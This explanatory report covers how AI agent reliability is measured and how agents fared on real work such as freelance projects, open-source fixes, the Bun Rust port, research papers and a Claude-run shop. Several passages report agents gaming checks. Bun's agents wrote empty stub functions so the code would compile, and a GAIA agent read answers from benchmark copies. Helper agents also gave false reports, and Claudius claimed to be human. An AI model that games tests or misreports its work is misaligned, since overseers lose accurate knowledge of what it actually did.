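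The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer with good automatic tests can have an agent write five versions of a function and keep one that works, so pass@5 describes what the programmer gets. A shop whose agent pays refunds can't make five attempts and keep the correct one, so pass@5 would overstate the agent's reliability there. Specialists sometimes mix up the names of these measures. For example, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, call τ-bench's measure pass@k while explaining that it does not take the best of k attempts.

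Two agents that are both 60% accurate can differ in consistency. A steady agent solves the same 60% of tasks on every run and fails the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on any run.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 1 | 0.04 |
| Outcome consistency over five runs, on average | 1 | 0.23 |

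Outcome consistency is the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It is 1 when all runs of each task end the same way and 0 when the runs of every task split evenly between success and failure. The steady agent is the better choice for the shop if the shop can work out which three in five tasks to give it.

The last two rows differ because a small number of runs makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. Five runs cannot split evenly, and sometimes they all agree by chance. If an agent's true outcome consistency is c, its score over K runs averages c + (1 − c)/K. For the erratic agent, that is 0.04 + 0.96/5, or about 0.23. Even an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2.

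### How the Princeton team measured reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used repeated runs to test much more than whether agents succeed. The Princeton University team examined how engineers treat reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial control, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change, and predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is how bad the failures are. Aviation's target for this is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

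The team turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Action mix | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Action order | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divided by the longer sequence |
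| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities as a share of their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with data and tools in altered formats |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
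| | Discrimination | The chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs that break no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only runs with a violation |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtracting the result from 1.

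The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions that people usually answer correctly but that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The researchers used 165 of these questions, each with a short answer that software can check. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys.

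The protocol called for five runs of each task. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero on models that allowed it. Some variation remained because servers do not always perform their arithmetic in the same order. The team used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. In another set of runs, software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls. A further set used different formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" for a departure time. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, then used GPT-4o to check the record of the run for broken rules.

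An earlier preprint of the study miscalculated outcome consistency. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the original formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in three. In effect, the old score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The range of 30% to 75% in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, refers to this share. Under the corrected formula, the 15 agents average between 0.55 and 0.87 across the two benchmarks. The final version also covers newer models and uses a repaired harness, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

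The correction did not remove the small-sample effect. The team chose to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate how an agent would behave over many more runs.

### Consistency barely moved

Princeton University also publishes a page of scores for each agent on each benchmark. The table below uses three of these pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. "Clean" means the 26 verified tasks. Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the comparison exaggerates how much the best models have improved.

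| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Action mix | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Action order | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Resources | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
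| Faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Prompts | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Harm | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Overall reliability, without safety | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy almost quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose by 0.07. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA is only 0.60, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page. A score that low means that the agent answered at least two in five questions correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others.

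Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for action mix and 0.53 for action order. Variation in order is often harmless. A refund agent, for example, can read the policy before or after it looks up the purchase. But order matters a great deal if the agent sometimes pays before checking who is asking. Resource use was also inconsistent. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean, compared with about a sixth of the mean on the airline tasks.

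Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. This is plausible, but part of the pattern comes from the formula for outcome consistency, which gives high scores to agents that fail nearly every task. The weakest agent on GAIA, with 12.9% accuracy, scores 0.84, the same as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has 79.2% accuracy. An agent with 12.9% accuracy could not score below 0.55 however erratic it was, because it succeeds too rarely to produce many mixed results.

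The number of tasks an agent solves every time is more useful to a deployer, and it can be estimated from the airline scores. The scores fit three runs per task rather than the five in the protocol, since GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of 26 tasks. Its outcome consistency, 0.829 before rounding, is consistent with 21 tasks that had the same result in every run and five that had mixed results. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time and 23 or 24 at least once, while GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13 every time and 18 or 19 at least once.

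GPT-5.5 solved about as many tasks in all three attempts as GPT-5.2 solved in at least one of three. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts, rose from roughly 48% to 71%, a large gain for an airline service desk. Outcome consistency barely changed because most of the improvement came from tasks that GPT-5.2 consistently failed and GPT-5.5 consistently solved, and the formula scores consistent failure the same as consistent success.

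### Confidence that rises with accuracy

Predictability improved more than any other part of the overall score. Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA.

An agent that reports 80% confidence on every refund and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its confidence to decide which refunds to send to a clerk. That requires discrimination. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On GAIA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.63 for calibration and 0.77 for discrimination. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.79 and 0.57. A shop would learn more about individual cases from the older model's confidence, even though the newer model is right far more often.

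Calibration and the Brier score also improve automatically when an overconfident agent becomes more accurate. An agent that got 79.2% of GAIA answers right and claimed 100% certainty on every one would score 0.79 on both. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.79 on calibration and 0.80 on the Brier score. The airline results show the same effect. If Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 had each claimed 90% confidence on every task, their Brier scores would have been 0.35, 0.67 and 0.83, close to their actual scores of 0.38, 0.69 and 0.84.

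Most of the apparent gain in predictability across these three models could therefore have come from accuracy alone, but this does not hold for every agent. One agent on GAIA had 68.5% accuracy and scored 0.97 for calibration and 0.80 for discrimination. It could not have achieved those two scores by claiming near-certainty every time. GPT-5.5 also did fairly well on GAIA, with 0.88 for calibration and 0.76 for discrimination, despite its poor consistency there.

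These figures all depend on asking the agent for a numerical rating of itself after the task. Other methods train a separate predictor on past runs or inspect the model's internal probabilities, but Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because it is the only method available to most customers of commercial models.

### Faults, rewordings and broken rules

Nearly every agent scored close to 1 for handling faults, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models cope well with technical failures but less well with rewordings. The test of technical failures was milder than its 20% injection rate suggests. In the study's pseudocode, the software that injects each fault also retries the failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so the agent would see an error on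 only about 2% of its calls. The retry code, which any deployer could write, would handle the other faults.

Rewording had a larger effect. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell by almost a third when the same questions came with typos and abbreviations, giving it a prompt score of 0.69. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues think the airline's limited set of tools protects an agent, because a slightly misread request still leads to one of a few valid actions. On the open web, the same misreading can start a different search. Some of the loss may also come from details missing in the rewordings. GPT-4o, which wrote them, was told to preserve every detail, but the automatic clean-up described in the paper removed only stray formatting and very short texts.

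Compliance with rules improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and customers who talked the agent out of a policy. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation across all models.

The difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is one run out of 78, which is too small to be meaningful. The 6% rate is also uncertain, because five violations in 78 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 14%, and the range is wider if several of the violations came from the same task.

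GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 implies that its rule violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. That average is above medium, although Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-4o rated the severity, and it is a weaker model than many of those it was judging. The researchers list their reliance on a model as judge among the study's limitations.

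### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash is 32 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its overall reliability is 0.84, up from 0.74. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Reliability improved more on the airline tasks.

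Trends in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare because the two scores have different scales. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and was already close to 1 for most agents, so that third had little room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much each score's shortfall from perfect shrank. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on the airline tasks fell by about three quarters and the reliability shortfall by nearly two thirds. Between the two Gemini Flash models on GAIA, the failure rate fell by about 60% and the reliability shortfall by less than 40%. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference was modest on the airline tasks.

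The way the score is calculated can make progress look slower or faster than it is. Outcome consistency gives an agent no credit for turning steady failures into steady successes, while the Brier score rises with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at judging its own limits. Six of the 15 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The team could not set the temperature of these models to zero, which left an extra source of variation in their results. Because five of the six date from 2025 or later, this may have lowered the consistency scores of newer models, although reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others.

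Two imperfect agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, so success rate alone doesn't show how reliable an agent is. If one always fails on the same tasks, its deployer can find those tasks and route them to a person. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfectly accurate agent, which would always be consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy.

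Their GAIA results support this reply. GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60, while another agent has 68.5% and 0.84. The small difference in accuracy does not explain the large difference in consistency. Two of the weaker agents also have similar accuracies, 30.8% and 33.2%, but their consistency scores are 0.73 and 0.58.

The objection gets stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%, though. At 95% accuracy, no agent can have an outcome consistency below 0.81, so scores have less room to differ. Pass^k remains informative for longer as accuracy rises, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task completes five runs in a row only 77% of the time. At very high accuracy, the severity of the few remaining failures matters most, and accuracy doesn't measure it.

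Consistency can also be undesirable. A person using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that varies its approach may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues respond that deployers can reweight the metrics or leave some out. The refund desk needs consistent outcomes, while a consistent approach mainly helps auditors.

### How far the results carry

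Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and confidently looks overconfident. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% for accuracy and 0.56 for predictability on the original 50 tasks of the airline test. On the 26 verified tasks, it scored 71.8% and 0.78.

Faults in the harness can have the opposite effect. Before the final version of the study, the GAIA agent failed every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. Each of those tasks would have counted as perfectly consistent. The team also found that the agent could reach the correct answers in a file stored next to the question or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and in many cases it had gone straight to such a copy. The team removed the answers from the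 file, hid the benchmark's name and blocked the common copies.

The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the study used only 26 airline tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. The time limit was five minutes for an airline task and ten for a GAIA question, so the study has little bearing on agents that work for hours. The team used one harness per benchmark and plans to test others, including the coding products Claude Code and Codex. They also excluded deliberate attacks, such as an email with hidden instructions for the agent, which a customer-service agent could receive from a stranger.

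Repeated runs show how often an agent fails, but someone has to read the runs to learn why. Ritchie and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, read agents' runs on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop did not stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched another way.

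Ritchie and colleagues find that weaker models mostly fail at planning and using tools, while stronger ones fail at common-sense reasoning. For example, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved a message from a parent whose son had bought something without permission. The package had arrived and the parent wanted a refund, but GPT-5 did not mark the message as a return. A clearer tool description may fix a badly formed search, but it would not have helped GPT-5 interpret this message. A completion rate of 60% does not show whether GPT-5.2 would fail the same 40% of tasks on a second attempt.

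Pan and colleagues want such tests to meet a stricter standard. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not estimate this for agents, because the field has no agreed definition of an agent's failure and no fixed set of demands or conditions to test against. They present their metrics as a working substitute until the field has both. Pan and colleagues think a team can define failure, demands and conditions for its own system, and they recommend reporting the chance that all k runs succeed.

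These tests also define success differently from most benchmarks. A correct answer reached through invalid reasoning counts as a failure, and an agent that recognises a gap in its evidence and hands the case to a person counts as reliable. GAIA is scored only on whether the answer matches, so a lucky guess earns credit and an honest "I could not find this" gets the same zero as an invented fact.

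Pan and colleagues say that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested. If a shop changes its agent's model, instructions or tools, it has to retest whatever the change could affect. It could run the new agent five times on each of 50 old refund cases with known outcomes, using a copy of its database. These 250 runs would show which kinds of case the agent handles correctly every time, but they would probably miss an error that occurs once in a thousand refunds.

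## Trials of agents on real work

In τ-bench, agents changed flights for simulated customers. Other researchers have given agents work that someone had wanted done, and asked people who knew that work whether they would accept the result. Their decision can depend on more than a matching answer or a correct database entry. A client can reject a video because it looks amateurish, and a programmer can reject working code because it would be hard to maintain.

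### Freelance projects

Researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from 240 projects. Most are samples of past work that the researchers bought from freelancers. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

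An agent receives the client's brief and input files but not the professional's finished work. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, which amounted to six projects. These were mostly cheap, and together made up 1.2% of what the professionals had charged for the whole set. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some submissions had more than one of these faults. In one typical case, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at making sound effects for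 a retro game, separating vocals from a backing track, designing logos and writing code for interactive charts.

The scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the update in July but put Fable 5 slightly higher, at 16.1%, as did the news site The Decoder.

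Fable 5's 15.8% is 38 of 240 projects. With a sample of that size, the true rate on similar projects could be about 12% to 21%, still far above the rate at launch. But some of the gain came from the harness. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The published scores do not separate the effect of better models from the effect of a better harness.

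The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an agent that opened the files and judged them. The researchers tuned this agent on older models, where its average matched the human verdicts, and then applied it to newer ones. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D file and looking around in it, and current agents are poor at operating such software.

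An automation rate of 100% would not mean that agents could replace freelancers, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the remaining tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. However, a rate of 16% may understate how useful the agents are, because a project counts as a failure even if a professional could fix it in ten minutes.

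### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can check code automatically by writing tests that run it and compare its behaviour with what they expect. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, uses such tests to grade agents on 500 real problems that people reported in open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its change to the code passes the tests.

METR (2026) asked whether the people who maintain those projects would have accepted the changes. It had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 changes by agents without telling them who had written each one. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with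 a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These milder complaints made up a larger share of the rejections for the later Claude models, while GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on code quality.

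Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular fix, so the test may reject a different fix that is just as good. METR checked for this by having the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found valid work for only one of 27 problems.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the complaints about quality, and does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. METR's finding that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores is weak, because it largely disappears when the analysis includes only the leading model of each period.

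### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in releasing memory had caused many crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run, but moving Bun to Rust meant translating 535,496 lines of code.

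In May 2026, Sumner had agents rewrite Bun in Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, mostly using a pre-release version of Fable 5. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest, but he also describes in detail what went wrong.

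Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and this discussion became a written guide for the other agents. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the new code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that the program would release the same memory twice, although the code compiled and looked plausible.

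The first attempt at the full set went wrong within two minutes. Agents working in the same folder ran version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did none of the work. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours the agents had stopped using such workarounds.

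The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. Two days after the first full run of Bun's own tests, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The agents had not deleted or skipped any tests, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

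Several features of the project made the result checkable. The tests were written in TypeScript and checked Bun's behavior, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing almost 1.4 million separate checks. The old program also served as a complete specification, even for odd cases. Sumner took advantage of this by asking for a literal translation and leaving improvements in style for later, so an engineer who knew the Zig version could compare the two side by side.

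The tests missed some regressions, meaning things that used to work and stopped working. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one place, a line both performed a necessary step and checked its result. Rust removes checks of that type from the finished version of a program, so the step disappeared there too, though not in the version developers use for debugging.

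The Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release. In a test that ran the same build 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has used the new Bun since June 2026, and Willison found the new Bun's version number in his own copy of Claude Code. In July, Sumner was still offering the new Bun itself only as a preview. About 4% of the Rust code was in blocks where the compiler's memory guarantees do not fully apply.

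### Felt speed and measured speed

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the port by hand, although he adds that they would never have taken the job on. The port took 11 days, so it would still have been faster than working by hand even if his estimate is much too high. On smaller jobs, people can think AI is saving them time when it isn't.

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). Yet the developers thought AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026). METR (2025) considered “people are bad at estimating speedup from AI” a more reliable lesson than the slowdown itself.

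Those figures describe the tools of early 2025. By August of that year, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, and METR began a second trial that month with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

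METR also doubts that the second trial measured the right tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is larger than its estimate. It also thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase.

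Agents also make working time harder to define. A developer may start an agent, spend 40 minutes on something else and come back to a finished change. Some participants said they could not easily report how long such a task had taken. The developer has saved effort, but the task may have taken just as long from start to finish, which could be one reason developers' sense of their speed differs from measurements.

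### Research questions with no test suite

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents work for which no automatic test exists. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not find the answers online. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as they would any conference submission.

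The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the web. The paper on personalities received a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the paper on data tables received a 1. Both scores were clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed servers and produced finished papers. They resolved every technical error except one, a bug in OpenClaw that the researchers had to patch. Before the trial, nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

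Their decisions about what to investigate were much worse. The agents began with ideas similar to the original authors', then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it had been looking for did not exist. One grader called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

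The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the paper. In about 15 rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it mixed the serious faults with many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how well the AI reviewers judged quality, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

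The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Helper agents made five false reports, and the main agent caught all of them. The team also repeated the question about data tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. That agent did find real data to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, and its work had many of the same faults.

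Two papers are a very small sample. Before seeing any results, the team's colleagues gave a median estimate of 30% for a paper's chance of getting at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate were right, both papers would still fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The low scores make a near miss unlikely, but the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

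In their earlier trial with a similar set-up, by contrast, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw built an iPhone app and released it without human help.

### A shop run by Claude

Running a shop is ongoing work, unlike writing a paper or a program. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which they called Claudius, did some of the work well, quickly finding suppliers for unusual requests, including Dutch specialities.

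Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, did poorly overall. It lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Anthropic's second report on the project (December 2025). Anthropic's test was whether it would hire Claudius for the job, and it concluded that it would not. The company expected better instructions, tools and models to fix most of the problems.

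For the second phase, Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, improved its tools and opened shops in New York and London. AllMind's *Project Vend*, an automated summary of the report, lists a customer database, a view of the stock and two more agents, one acting as chief executive and the other making merchandise. The business became profitable, but according to The Decoder, people could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal errors and erratic decisions.

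The model, the tools and the locations all changed between the phases, so nobody can tell which change produced the profit. Many of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the agent, so an ordinary shop might see fewer attempts at manipulation, though perhaps more serious ones. Profit is an objective measure, but it is known only later. An agent that sells a cube at a loss completes a sale and satisfies a customer, and gets no sign at the time that it has made a mistake.

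### Which tasks went well

The table sets out the trials in which agents worked largely on their own.

| | How people or software checked the work | Undoing a mistake | Instructions | Time for people to do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Compiler and about 60,000 tests, then an engineer | Easy before release | The old program | Three engineers for a year (estimate) | In use, after 19 known regressions |
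| Open-source fixes | Tests, then a maintainer | Easy before adoption | A reported problem | Not comparable: short changes, about 17 lines on average | Maintainers would reject about half of those that passed tests |
| Freelance projects | Human evaluators | Easy before delivery | A client's brief | 11.5 hours (median) | 15.8% acceptable (Fable 5) |
| Research papers | AI reviewers, then authors of the original papers | Easy, but uses up time | An open question | Months | Both rejected |
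| Project Vend | Sales and profit | Hard once a sale is complete | Run the shop at a profit | Continuous | A loss, then a profit |

In these trials, the length of a task explains little about whether agents succeeded. The port was by far the longest job, and it succeeded, while maintainers rejected many changes of a few lines. In the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, too, agents did no worse on projects that took professionals longer. Agents do succeed less often on longer tasks in METR's time-horizon tests, but those tests use technical tasks that are much more alike.

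The simple model of compounding errors would have predicted that the port would almost certainly fail. It succeeded because the compiler and the tests caught most mistakes while the agents were still working, and an agent could repair one file without redoing the others. A compiler error also includes the file and line of the problem. The AI reviewers of the research papers reported failure just as reliably, but their comments did not lead the agents to a better experiment.

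Checks help only to the extent that they measure what people want from the work. When the goal was to get the code to compile, Bun's agents wrote empty functions. The open-source agents' code passed its tests, but maintainers rejected some of it because it was hard to read, which the tests did not measure. Sumner could rely more on tests because he wanted the new program to behave like the old one and was willing to tidy the code later.

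Agents can fail even when their instructions are clear. A professional had completed each freelance project using the same brief and files, yet Fable 5 failed at more than four in five. Many of these projects require an agent to judge how something looks, sounds or moves, and Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the early failures to agents' inability to check and correct such work.

Being able to undo an agent's mistakes limits the harm enough to learn from them, though it does not make the agent more accurate. Sumner's machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and he lost some hours and some money to the agents' early blunders. Claudius could not take back the tungsten cubes. The refund desk is somewhere in between. Software can check the date and the amount before a payment goes out, but no test can confirm that the kettle arrived with a cracked lid.

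These comparisons can't prove that checks caused the difference in results. Fable 5 did both the port and the freelance projects, so the model alone does not explain the difference, but the port's budget was about 1,100 times the limit for a freelance project. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their procedures, while the agents in the research trial had no guidance specific to their questions.

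Selection bias is another problem. Sumner did not expect the port to work and had planned to give it a week. If the tests had kept failing, he might have dropped it without writing about it, and other engineers may have abandoned similar attempts without reporting them. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when Gergely met Sumner. Outsiders therefore could not have tried to repeat the port with the same model at that time.

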